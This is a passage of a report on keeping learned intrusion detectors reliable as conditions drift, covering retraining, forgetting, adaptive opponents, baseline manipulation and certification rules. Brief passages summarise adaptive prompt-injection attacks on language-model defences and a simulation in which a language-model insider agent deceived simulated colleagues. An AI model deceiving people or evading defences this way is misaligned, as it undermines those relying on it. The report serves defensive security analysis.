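| No drift, 2,000 new examples of each kind | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Drift, 512 new examples of each kind | +8.90 | +2.13 | +1.44 |

Retraining on a small fresh sample improved the detector when the traffic had changed but made it worse when the traffic had not. A false alarm from a drift monitor can therefore lead an operator to replace a good detector with a worse one. Under drift, increasing the sample from 512 to 2,000 examples added 0.4 to 1.7 points, mainly because false positives fell.

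The way the software rescales each measurement before classifying traffic had a larger effect. Always updating lost an average of about 5 points on ToN-IoT when the new models had to use the old model's scaling, but gained about 1 point on the same traffic when each new model had its own. The loss varied widely across the 30 runs. Half lost less than 2.4 points, but seven lost more than ten.

These losses occurred in constructed streams. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found no net harm from always installing the new model. Retraining is probably worthwhile on average when there is enough new data. However, their experiments had hundreds of labelled attacks for each update, and a security team might have none.

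### Where the labels come from

According to Mousavipour and colleagues, detectors are usually retrained either on fully labeled new data or only on data known to be harmless. Both kinds of data are hard to obtain in practice. Their own system labels new network traffic automatically, and they report F1 scores up to 11.7 percent higher than those of an earlier adaptation method.

Automatic labels can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. If the detector classifies an intruder in fog as an empty scene, and the software uses that label for training, the next version is trained to miss people in fog. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a self-updating malware detector that deteriorated as it trained on its own unverified labels.

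A more cautious approach is to have people label a few selected events, which *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) calls active learning. Staged intrusions can supply the malicious examples, as in the few labelled recordings that He and colleagues used to adapt a detector to a new fence.

### Forgetting last winter

A model that continues training only on new data can lose skills it had before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for older conditions, and training on the new data doesn't penalise errors on those conditions.

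This has a direct equivalent in surveillance video. Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *CADE*, trained four anomaly detectors on the 13 camera scenes of the ShanghaiTech dataset, one scene after another, then tested them on all the scenes. They compared the results with those from training on all the scenes together and from their own method, CADE. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance level.

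| Detector | One scene after another | One after another, with CADE | All scenes together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sultani | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MIST | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RTFM | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| UR-DMU | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

RTFM had the highest score when it trained on all the scenes together and the lowest when it trained scene by scene, so a detector's initial accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will perform after updates. These results concern changes of scene, not season, but a fence camera that continues training through the summer could, by the same mechanism, lose its ability to recognise people in snow. An ordinary test in July would not reveal the loss.

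The most common remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into each update. Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that replay methods gave the best overall results on network data. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026), a study of optical networks, replaces some recent harmless samples in each update with stored attacks. When an earlier attack returned, accuracy recovered 6 percent faster than with a baseline method that uses a deeper network.

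Replay requires the operator to keep old data, which privacy rules may forbid. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid keeping it by training two generators, one for normal events and one for anomalies, that produce artificial versions of past examples. They also average the scores of three classifiers, so that one can detect an anomaly that the others now miss.

A detector can lose less performance than this when it is updated in use. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Video Anomaly Detection in the Wild* (2024), a detector based on people's body positions learned continuously from a new environment. Even in the hardest conditions, it was about 89 percent as effective as a version trained offline.

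There is less evidence on user logs. *METANOIA* (2025), which covers attacks on individual computers, treats a user's move to new software or a new work environment as drift. According to the paper, simply adding incremental learning to such a detector would weaken its ability to find intrusions. None of this work compares a new threshold with a retrained model on employee logs, so an insider-threat team would have to run that comparison itself.

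### Guards and simpler sensors

Turning off a classifier removes its errors but also its filtering. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to review, an operator would need nearly seven hours to get through the roughly 800 unfiltered nuisance alarms a day at Sandia's two-fence perimeter. The 5,000 from one rainy day at a traditional perimeter would take about 42 hours, enough to keep two operators busy nearly around the clock.

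Simpler sensors also drift, so the best backup is one with different weaknesses, such as a buried cable sensor to back up a camera. Patrols help too, though a guard who passes every hour can easily miss someone who crosses in a minute. A site can measure how well these backups work by staging intrusions with the classifier turned off, preferably before it needs to rely on them.

For insider threats, a company can fall back on fixed rules and tighter access, such as blocking removable drives or requiring a second person to approve large downloads. These measures don't depend on a baseline, but they only cover the methods someone thought to restrict.

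### Releasing an update

An operator can first run the new model beside the old one on live data while the old one still controls the alarms. If the two models judge 10,000 events in a month and disagree on 300, staff can review those 300 instead of all 10,000. Events that only the old model flagged matter most, because they may be intrusions that the new one would miss. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both models make, and a month of data doesn't cover seasonal changes. During the changeover, the operator can let either model raise an alarm. Detection then can't fall below the old model's level, though there will be more false alarms.

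The next check is to run the updated detector on a fixed set of old tests, which should show whether it has lost any earlier abilities. For a detector that monitors a fence, the set could include recordings of people crawling and running, and of snow and fog. For one that monitors employee logs, it could include simulated thefts by several methods. These examples must stay out of the training data, and some should stay hidden from the developers.

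Results should be reported separately for each kind of attack. On the 2015 water-treatment data, Koistinen and colleagues found that a simple autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.72 although it detected only 5 of the 41 attacks. With the same method of choosing a threshold, their own model scored 0.77 and detected 15. The scores were close because one long attack made up more than 40 percent of the attack data. An updated detector could therefore stop detecting several short attacks with little change in its overall F1 score.

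Recorded tests do not include the site's current cameras and sensors, so the operator also has to repeat the site tests. The operator can run both models on the same staged crossings, which makes the comparison more precise. But if the new model misses one in ten of the intrusions that the old model catches, and catches none that the old model misses, a test with 20 crossings will show no difference about 12 percent of the time. With 60 crossings, that falls to about 0.2 percent.

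Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested a much less demanding check, which installs the new model only if it does at least as well as the old one on 32 or 64 labelled examples. The check helped when the new model had less training data or had to use the old scaling. When the two models had equal data and their own scaling, it had no detectable benefit on average. For a security operator, the check may still be worth running to protect against an occasional very bad update.

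Finally, the operator needs to be able to restore the old model. This requires saving it with its threshold, baseline and scaling, since a model may perform badly with another version's settings. The operator should also decide in advance what triggers a return, such as four misses in 20 staged intrusions, and practise the switch. The old model was presumably drifting when the operator replaced it, so the site may need extra guards after a return. The operator can also use the saved copy if someone has corrupted the update.

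### Frozen or updated

A frozen model performs worse as the data changes, but updating it produces a model that the original tests don't cover. At the Danish harbour, a frozen detector lost almost three-quarters of its January score by September. Updating it might have prevented much of that loss, but each update would have produced a detector with no test results of its own.

Retesting every version properly takes a lot of staff time. At the staffing assumed for seeded tests, 30 crossings in each of 40 zones take 900 staff hours, so monthly updates would need about six full-time staff for testing alone. If a model updates itself every night and the site tests it once a month, about 29 of every 30 versions run without a site test. Whether each version also needs new approval depends on what the certificate covers, which is a legal question.

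Updating less often reduces the work involved. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), periodic retraining gave much better average results than a frozen model, and retraining only after detected drift did about as well as retraining at every interval. If this also holds for cameras and employee logs, an operator could retrain and retest only a few times a year.

For changes that recur, an operator could also keep several frozen models. A site could train one for winter and one for summer, test each in its own season, and switch between them by date or temperature. Every model in service would have passed its own tests. Switching models would not help with a new building beside the fence or a new software agent in the office, because no saved model would have been trained for those conditions.

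## What changes when an opponent causes the shift?

So far, most of the changes in weather, sites and software have had nothing to do with the detector. An opponent, however, can choose the conditions in which it works badly. Suppose a camera system detects 98 percent of intruders in clear weather, which lasts 90 percent of the time, and 50 percent in fog, which lasts the other 10 percent. Its average over the year is

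0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.2%.

An intruder who can wait for fog has only a 50 percent chance of being detected.

More generally, let *q*(*c*) be the share of time that condition *c* lasts, and *d*(*c*) the probability of detection in that condition. For intruders who arrive without regard to the conditions, the relevant figure is the average:

Σ *q*(*c*) *d*(*c*).

For an opponent who chooses, it is the minimum:

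min over *c* in *R* of *d*(*c*),

where *R* is the set of conditions within the opponent's reach. The shares *q*(*c*) have dropped out, so a fog that comes on three nights a year matters as much as one that comes every week, provided that the opponent can wait for it.

This affects which improvements are worth paying for. Raising clear-weather detection from 98 to 99.9 percent lifts the yearly average to 94.9 percent, and raising detection in fog from 50 to 70 percent lifts it to 95.2 percent. These averages are almost the same, but only the improvement in fog helps detect an intruder who waits for fog.

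A worst-case claim also needs more testing. If a site distinguishes ten conditions and the system detects all 30 test crossings in each, the results support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that detection is at least 90 percent in all ten. However, a system with a true detection rate of 98 percent in every condition would detect all 300 crossings only about 0.2 percent of the time. The site would need a larger test that tolerates some misses, or a nearly perfect system.

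Operators can also directly improve protection in the bad conditions. The NRC's draft guide on perimeter alarms warns that fog scatters infrared beams, so beam sensors may not suit foggy sites. Where guards watch the fence themselves, it advises plants to consider compensating when darkness, rain, fog or snow reduces visibility. It says random patrols inside the fence are preferable to regular ones because they are more likely to interrupt a planned act.

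### The weakest path and the stated threat

Physical-protection analysts already rate a whole system by its most vulnerable path. The International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a 2007 chapter on evaluating nuclear sites, describes how analysts divide a site into nested areas, list every way through each boundary, and join these into paths from the outside to the target. A typical facility has hundreds of paths. Because a thief also has to get out again, the number of possible routes for theft is the square of the number of ways in.

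Snell (2014) works through a small invented site with two boundaries.

| Boundary | Probability of detection for each way through | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | Gate 50%, fence 35% | 35% |
| Inner | Duct 75%, door 90%, wall 99% | 75% |

Using the lowest figure at each boundary, the chance of detecting the intruder at one or the other is

1 − (1 − 0.35)(1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.84.

Averaging the figures at each boundary would give 93 percent instead. Detection at the target comes too late to count, because the sabotage takes 50 seconds and the guards need 70 to respond. For larger sites, Snell's *Path Analysis* describes software that generates every path and keeps the one on which guards are least likely to interrupt the attack in time.

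Without some limit on the opponent, the minimum would be close to zero, because a strong enough attacker could overcome any site's defenses. IAEA's *Nuclear security assessment methodologies for regulated facilities* (2019) therefore describes assurance against the threat that the State has defined. This is usually a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to stop. Every attacker within that description counts. Sandt and Williams (2022), in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, point out that security has no one-in-a-million threshold below which analysts can ignore a scenario. An opponent can deliberately cause a combination of failures that a safety engineer might be able to disregard as very unlikely.

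For a learned detector, the threat description should also state what the opponent knows about the software. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI systems that browse the web, gives a good, specific example. Its adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but not its internal weights, and gets up to ten rounds of trial and error. A perimeter operator might similarly assume that an intruder knows the fence layout and sensor types but not the alarm thresholds.

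### Inputs that look harmless

An opponent may also try to make an attack look harmless to the classifier. According to ITEA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from a project on protecting critical infrastructure, small changes can make a detector miss an object in an image that still looks normal to a person. Nobody can list every possible image the way an analyst can list every door and duct at a site. Mathematical guarantees cover only changes below a stated size, so operators also depend on testing and other sensors.

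The other sensors should work on a different physical principle. The NRC draft recommends dissimilar techniques because an intruder then has to defeat both at once. ITEA makes a similar case for millimetre-wave radar, which fog, smoke and darkness hardly affect.

How much this helps depends on how the operator combines the alarms. Suppose each of two sensors independently detects 90 percent of intruders, and an opponent then reduces one sensor's detection rate to 10 percent.

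| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection before | Detection after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 91% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 9% |

The "either" rule raises an alarm when either sensor triggers, so nuisance alarms from the two sensors add up. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most of these alarms, which makes it attractive when no one is attacking, but an opponent then needs to defeat only one sensor.

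When a classifier filters another sensor's alarms, as in the design Galiardi and colleagues proposed, an alarm gets through only if the sensor and the classifier agree. An operator could therefore leave one independent sensor unfiltered and accept its nuisance alarms.

### A baseline that someone can influence

If a baseline updates itself, a patient insider may be able to shift it until unusual behaviour looks normal. Several defences exist, but they all create work when employees change their habits for innocent reasons.

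The simplest way to detect gradual change is to keep a **frozen reference** from a period that analysts have reviewed, and compare new activity with both it and the updating baseline. However, comparison with the frozen reference also flags every promotion and change of project. If a tenth of 5,000 employees depart from the reference for legitimate reasons in a year, and each case takes 15 minutes to review, the team spends 125 hours on them.

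Another defence is to **limit how fast the baseline may move**. If the normal number of files a day can rise by at most 2 percent a month, it can rise by at most 27 percent in a year, whatever the incoming data look like. An employee whose baseline starts at 20 files a day would end the year with a baseline of at most about 25. But if that employee takes a new job that requires 60 files a day, the baseline will take more than four and a half years to catch up. Analysts must therefore be able to approve a faster change, and the firm has to control who can approve one.

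**Comparison with peers** handles mergers and new software better, because changes that affect a whole team largely cancel out. The comparison should use a figure that one person cannot move much. In a team of 12, one member who opens 60 extra files raises the average by 5 but may hardly move the median. This method works poorly for someone with no real peers, such as a firm's only database administrator, and it can fail if several people act together.

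Relying on colleagues' suspicions is riskier. *HBEE* (2026) simulated a workplace with language-model agents, including an insider instructed to avoid attention. The agents playing colleagues became less suspicious of this insider than of a randomly chosen innocent employee, but the insider's score from individual behaviour did not change. Real colleagues may be easier or harder to mislead than simulated ones, but the result is a reason not to let a good reputation cancel an alert from the logs.

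Finally, someone has to review the training data. ITEA warns that insiders may be able to alter these data and that the effects can remain hidden until the model is in use. If someone has mislabelled 100 of 100,000 clips, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has only a 26 percent chance of seeing any of them. Checking 3,000 raises the chance to 95 percent and takes a little over eight hours at ten seconds a clip. The reviewer still has to recognise that the label is wrong.

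Records of who added each clip make the search easier. The NRC draft already directs plants to record a justification whenever they change a sensor's settings, and at some facilities it requires at least two trained people for detection system repairs. An operator could apply both rules to training data and model updates.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Suppose developers collect 200 recorded attacks and improve a detector until it catches 196 of them. The 98 percent detection rate applies only to those recordings. Some of the improvement may come from quirks of the recordings, and an opponent has no reason to repeat an attack that the detector is known to catch.

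In an *adaptive evaluation*, testers study the defence and revise their attacks in response. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the practice in machine learning to work from 2018, which showed that a family of defences for classifiers had seemed robust only because the tests were faulty. Adaptive evaluation is based on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works.

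*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examined defences that protect language models from hidden malicious instructions. It found that the defences that did best against fixed attacks stopped nearly all of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. The gap could be quite different for a system that monitors a fence, because an attacker can send a language model many messages at little risk, while someone who fails to climb a fence may be arrested.

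Adding last year's staged attacks to the training data does not solve the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that training against a fixed set of attacks fails quickly once the attacker adapts. Training has produced meaningful robustness only when it included a continuing search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack that search covered.

There is little evidence on surveillance systems. ITEA finds that researchers who combine several sensors often test what happens when one fails or sends corrupted data, but rarely test a coordinated attack on more than one. It recommends reporting performance under attack alongside the ordinary score. Sandia plans a vulnerability assessment by specialists who know the algorithm. This comes closest to an adaptive test of a perimeter system, but it will not give detection rates from before and after the testers adapted.

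An operator could make this comparison by staging two rounds of intrusions, one by testers who know nothing about the detector and one by testers who have studied it. With 30 attempts in each round, a drop from 28 detections to 18 would be hard to attribute to chance, but a drop from 28 to 25 could easily be chance. The operator also needs to report what the testers knew and how many practice attempts they had, since more knowledge or practice should lower the number of detections in the second round.

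### How much an opponent really gains

Real intruders may know very little about the detector. If only a quarter of them wait for fog and the rest arrive at random, the camera system from the beginning of this section detects about 82 percent, compared with 50 percent in the worst case. Intruders' lack of feedback also protects the system. Suppose each new way of crossing has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping detection. Someone who could rehearse ten ways in private would have a 65 percent chance of finding one that works, but at a real fence the first attempt would probably raise an alarm. The risk of private rehearsal is a good reason to restrict access to copies of the software and to the scores it produces.

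An opponent needs no technical knowledge to choose a foggy day for an attack. Limited effort can also be enough against software. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for a language model that looks up documents. The defence did considerably worse against an attacker the paper calls adaptive but minimal than the non-adaptive results had suggested. Insiders often know the system well because they work with it.

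Layers of defence also limit what an opponent gains, though less than the usual formula suggests when the layers share a weakness. Suppose a second camera with the same detection rates watches an inner fence. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives

1 − (1 − 0.932)² ≈ 99.5%.

However, the same fog makes both cameras miss more intruders. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, the true average detection rate is 97.5 percent, and an intruder who waits for fog has a 25 percent chance of getting past both. A buried cable at the inner fence would help more than the second camera, even if the cable detected somewhat fewer intruders in clear weather.

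*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines what such layers have in common for language models. It tests them with attackers who know the defence, and identifies the one defence it could not test this way within its budget. A perimeter supplier could likewise identify the conditions or attacks it had not managed to test adaptively.

Designing for the worst case also causes more false alarms. Suppose the camera's scores for harmless events and for intruders follow normal distributions with the same spread, and 1 percent of harmless events score high enough to trigger an alarm. A site with 1,000 harmless events a day would then have 10 false alarms a day. To detect intruders in fog, the operator has to lower the threshold, which increases that number.

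| Detection wanted in fog | False alarms a day at that threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | about 150 |
| 98% | about 390 |

Keeping the lowest threshold all year would produce an average of 390 false alarms a day, and staff might come to ignore alarms, as they did at Y-12. Lowering the threshold only when visibility is poor reduces the long-run average to about 48. But the alarms then arrive when the operator can see least on the screen, so even a correct alarm may be hard to confirm. The NRC draft says sites should check that staff can assess what they see in various kinds of weather. In thick fog, a site may do better with radar or extra guards than with a more sensitive camera.

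### What to publish and what to withhold

An operator who publishes detection rates for each kind of weather shows buyers and regulators the weak points, but also shows opponents when to attack. In the fog example, keeping the weakness secret raises detection by 43 percentage points, the difference between the average and the worst case, if the opponent doesn't already know about it. But most intruders could guess that a camera works poorly in fog, and even a 30 percent chance that the opponent knows lowers expected detection to about 80 percent.

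Secrecy also hides bad results from people who could act on them. The public learned of the compromised guard tests at Y-12 through the inspector general.

The NRC's draft guide on perimeter alarms gives the detection goal, the number of test crossings and the pass marks. It lists two guides on applying the design basis threats for sabotage and theft as not publicly available. The NRC also withholds its guide to contingency plans for nuclear power plants, including a draft revision from June 2026, though the title and date are public. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the testing method is sound without learning how a particular plant performed or what attack it prepares for.

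Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which the attacks take the defence into account, to avoid relying on opponents not knowing how the system works (security through obscurity). A security operator can test the same way and still keep the results confidential. It could publish the test method, the number of trials, the software version and the range of conditions covered, but show the conditions in which the system performs worst at each site only to the regulator and to independent testers with clearance.

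A secret is safer to rely on if it is easy to change. If alarm thresholds or patrol times leak, the operator can replace them within a day, but moving a fence or a row of cameras may take months. The operator should therefore assume that the opponent already knows the layout when calculating the site's worst-case figure.

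## What can a certificate for such a system cover?

A certificate can cover a product, a single installation, or an operator's process for keeping a system working. Product approval applies to a type of camera, radar or software wherever a customer installs it. Site approval applies to one installation, with its own fence, weather and staff. Process approval applies to the operator's routine, including how often staff test the system, who may change its settings and what happens after a failed test.

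These approvals can stop being valid for different reasons. A product rating from a desert test range may not apply on a lake shore, and a site approval from July may not apply in January. An approved process can remain valid through both changes if it includes retesting, but on its own it doesn't provide a probability of detection.

Suppliers sometimes blur the difference. A brochure from Allied Universal (2025) says that a fence sensor "complies with" the NRC's guide on perimeter alarms. The guide doesn't approve products, and its main tests can only be run once the sensor is installed on a plant's own perimeter. At most, the claim means that the sensor can pass those tests at a suitable site.

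The table compares the NRC with the EU AI Act and the Office of International Nuclear Security (INS), a US programme that works with other countries to protect nuclear material.

| Regime | Product | One installation | Operator's process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | No general approval, but a report on a technology can support many applications | Yes, through the plant's security plan | Yes, through the same plan |
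| EU AI Act | Yes, usually through the supplier's own assessment | No | No approval, though operators have duties |
| INS | No | No | No, but experts want it to develop test methods |

### Sandia's route to acceptance

US nuclear power plants must follow security plans that the NRC has approved. The NRC therefore decides how each plant may use a detection system, and every plant that wants a new kind of system has to make its own case. To make this easier for Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), its software for combining sensors, Sandia has prepared a *topical report*, a type of document that the NRC can review once and later applicants can cite. DMA did well in most field trials but had trouble with runners and wildlife at one lakeside plant.

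*Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) concludes that a commercial plant could use the system for detection and assessment, but only with performance testing and a number of exemptions or approved alternatives. Sandia estimates that a perimeter with DMA would cost 40 percent less than a traditional one, partly because it would need no separate sectors, perimeter lighting or cable trenches. Much of the expected saving depends on design changes that may need an exemption or approved alternative. For example, a plant needs an exemption to remove the isolation zone, the clear area on either side of the fence. Keeping a single fence avoids some of the further problems with access gates.

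Perimeter segments may be the hardest issue to resolve. The NRC's guide divides a perimeter into segments of at most 100 metres, whereas Sandia designed DMA to watch in all directions at once. Horowitz considers it highly likely that this difference will affect the NRC's acceptance. He also expects differences in soil, sunlight and wind to require tests of individual segments, so a plant would still have to test its own perimeter even if the NRC accepted the topical report.

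The draft guide adds that both the plant and a qualified independent agent, such as a national laboratory, must test a novel system before the NRC considers it. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it developed DMA, so another laboratory would be a more convincing choice. Part 53, a newer licensing route, has security rules meant to suit any technology, but its guidance still refers to the 1997 perimeter guide, which the NRC has called out of date.

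The vulnerability assessment that the NRC requested is a separate step. In the plan, Russell considers it essential that NRC specialists take part and desirable that other federal attack teams do. Sandia's staff would try to defeat the system first, and outside teams would follow in March or April 2026. After each successful attack, analysts would work out whether a sensor or the algorithm had failed.

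Secrecy makes the results hard to use. Testers in the field record only a number and "detected" or "not detected", because a description of the attack together with its outcome may be classified. The small company that wrote the code has no staff with security clearances, so the people best able to fix a weakness might not be allowed to know what it is. Russell's plan leaves this problem to classification officials.

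The assessment was due to finish in June 2026. As of early October, neither Sandia nor the NRC appears to have published an outcome, and there is no public sign that the NRC has accepted DMA for a commercial plant. The lack of public information is weak evidence either way, because Sandia expected to restrict the main report and classify any weaknesses.

Even a good result would apply only to development code that Sandia intends to replace. The plan covers only physical attacks, and a separate assessment of cyber attacks has to wait for the rewritten software. Russell gives September 2028 as the target for a commercial version, which would need its own tests.

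A system may also have to satisfy more than one agency. According to Evans (2026), in *PPS Alignment Between DOE-NE and NRC*, reactor companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programmes face different requirements for the department's authorisation and for a commercial licence. The department counts the operator's assessment as part of detection, but according to Horowitz, the NRC treats it separately. The same system could therefore meet a 90 percent goal under only one of these definitions.

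Approval in one country may be slow to carry over to another. *Twenty Years and Counting* (Eggers and Anderson, 2023) describes a method for monitoring plant instruments that the Sizewell B power station in Britain has used with regulatory approval since 2005. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the same method only in 2021. The paper also notes that software connected to a US plant's control systems can face years of review, while software on the business network falls under corporate procedures. A monitor for office logs would therefore probably face a lighter engineering review than one connected to plant equipment.

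### Shared methods instead of a product list

The 15 laboratory specialists whom Baweja and colleagues consulted generally agreed that INS should not become a product certification body. One said the programme has to do some testing, but "not in a way that produces a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". They wanted it to develop test methods and realistic scenarios, which its partners could apply to their own requirements. National regulators would continue to set the standards.

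This approach suits systems whose performance depends on the site. A plant in Finland could run a shared test in its own snow, whereas an American product rating might be based on trials in a desert. But every site would need people who can run the tests properly, and a supplier might have to repeat similar trials for each customer. A buyer could also set a low standard and still describe the method as internationally recognised.

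Baweja and colleagues also suggest an integrated testbed for cameras, video analytics and access control. Regulators could use it to evaluate AI systems in licence applications. But once several products have been through the same scenarios, the results will look a lot like the matrix the expert wanted to avoid. Publishing the conditions and number of trials beside each result would at least make it harder to read them as a general ranking.

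### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly through the companies that supply it. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines by their use. The EU published the latest amendments on 24 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, its official legal database.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An intrusion detector at a power station could count as high-risk, but one at a furniture warehouse would not. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

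The amendments make the supplier's stated purpose more important. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency don't count. Classifiers that filter alarms are a difficult case because a supplier could market one as a way to save operators' time, even though a mistake could hide an intruder.

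| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person detector at a warehouse fence | No | It identifies nobody, and the site is not critical infrastructure |
| Person detector at a power station | Probably, if its stated purpose is to protect people or property | Safety component in electricity supply |
| Cameras that compare passing faces with a database | Yes | Remote biometric identification |
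| Gate that checks a face against the holder's own badge | No | Annex III excludes this kind of verification |
| Software that scores employees' behaviour for insider threat | Probably | Worker monitoring |

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the high-risk uses. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those with a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. A detector with a personal baseline for each employee would very likely count as profiling. A monitor that also tries to infer employees' emotions is already illegal, with limited exceptions. Other borderline cases may become clearer when the European Commission finishes its classification guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as drafts.

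Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults in its surroundings, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with its training data. If the system keeps learning in use, they must limit feedback loops in which its biased outputs affect later inputs.

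The Article sets no minimum probability of detection. Technical standards should eventually explain how to meet the requirements, but the European Parliament and Council cite delays to those standards as one reason for the amendments. Article 10 deals more directly with distribution shift. Under it, training and test data must take account of the place and setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A supplier that intends to sell across Europe could meet this requirement with data from many sites without including any from the customer's fence.

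Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, suppliers of systems for critical infrastructure and worker monitoring assess their own systems before sale. Remote biometric identification systems need an outside assessor unless the supplier has fully applied the relevant standards. A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the supplier planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

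A model that retrains every night could keep its approval while running versions that nobody has tested at the site. Snow, a new fence and a merger change the data without changing the system, so none of them requires a new assessment. But an operator who retrains the model in an unplanned way may make a substantial modification and take on the supplier's duties.

Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring suppliers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. Mondaq reports that suppliers no longer have to follow a Commission template when planning this monitoring. For a security detector, a useful plan would need results from staged intrusions, since customers rarely learn about undetected intruders.

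According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to those intended for public authorities. This gives some suppliers a reason to leave an old detector unchanged, even when the data have changed and it needs a redesign.

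### A guarantee about pixels

Machine-learning researchers also use "certificate" for a mathematical proof about a model's answer to one input. *Randomised smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a widely used guarantee in 2019, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
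2. Classify every copy. The most common answer becomes the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate *p*_A, a lower bound on the probability of that answer under noise, and *p*_B, an upper bound on the probability of the next most likely answer.
4. Calculate the radius

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

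If the two bounds are correct, changing the picture by less than *R* cannot change the smoothed answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, σ is 0.25, and the classifier finds a person in all 1,000 noisy copies. The formula for a clean run of walk tests gives a *p*_A of 0.997 at 95 percent confidence. With only two possible answers, *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.75, or 0.69.

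The guarantee covers every change smaller than the certified radius, including one designed by an attacker who knows the model perfectly. No number of trial attacks could show this. But the radius is tiny compared with natural changes in a 640 by 480 pixel image.

| Change to the picture | Size | Multiple of the radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Every pixel brightens by one grey level out of 255 | 2.2 | 3 |
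| Fog changes every pixel by 50 grey levels | 109 | 160 |

More noise gives a larger radius as long as the classifier can still recognise the person. But to cover this fog, σ would have to be about 40, which is 40 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could find a person in such a noisy picture.

Developers can instead add noise to a single property, such as overall brightness. This can guarantee the answer over a much wider range of brightness, because the proof no longer has to cover every pattern of pixel changes. Fog also lowers contrast and hides distant objects, so a proof about brightness alone doesn't cover it. A new fence is even harder to cover, because no simple formula turns pictures of the old fence into pictures of the new one.

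The guarantee also doesn't establish that the classifier's output is correct, only that it stays the same under small changes to the image. If the classifier mistakes a person crawling in fog for an empty strip, a large radius means only that it will repeat the mistake when the image changes slightly.

The guarantee doesn't address the main risk from a patient insider. Suppose a log monitor measures file copies in units of five, the employee's usual standard deviation, and flags a day with 400 copies. A radius of 0.69 guarantees that it would still flag a day with about 397. The employee can instead copy 30 files a day for two weeks. If the baseline updates during that time, the old guarantee no longer applies to the detector in use.

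### A certificate for one site

A more useful certificate would state the conditions under which it is valid and what happens when they end. Ternholm is a fictional coastal research reactor with four fence zones, each with a thermal camera and a learned classifier. Its certificate combines site approval with process approval.

| Part | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | At 95 percent confidence, at least 80 percent of people raise an alarm in every tested combination of zone, weather and movement |
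| Evidence | 30 crossings in each combination, with at most two misses in any of them |
| Operating envelope | Dry weather or rain, visibility above 200 metres, −5 to 30 °C, no lying snow, short grass, and the fence, cameras and software used in the tests |
| Threat assumed | One or two outsiders on foot who know the layout and sensor types but cannot alter the software |
| Drift monitor | A daily summary of each camera's images and scores, compared with the test period |
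| Seeded tests | Five unannounced crossings a week, with equal numbers in each zone over four weeks |
| Suspension | Conditions outside the envelope, three misses in a four-week round of 20 crossings, a drift signal that staff cannot explain within 48 hours, or an unapproved change to the system or the ground |
| Fallback | Unfiltered alarms from a buried cable, plus guards at the affected zones |
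| Expiry | 12 months |

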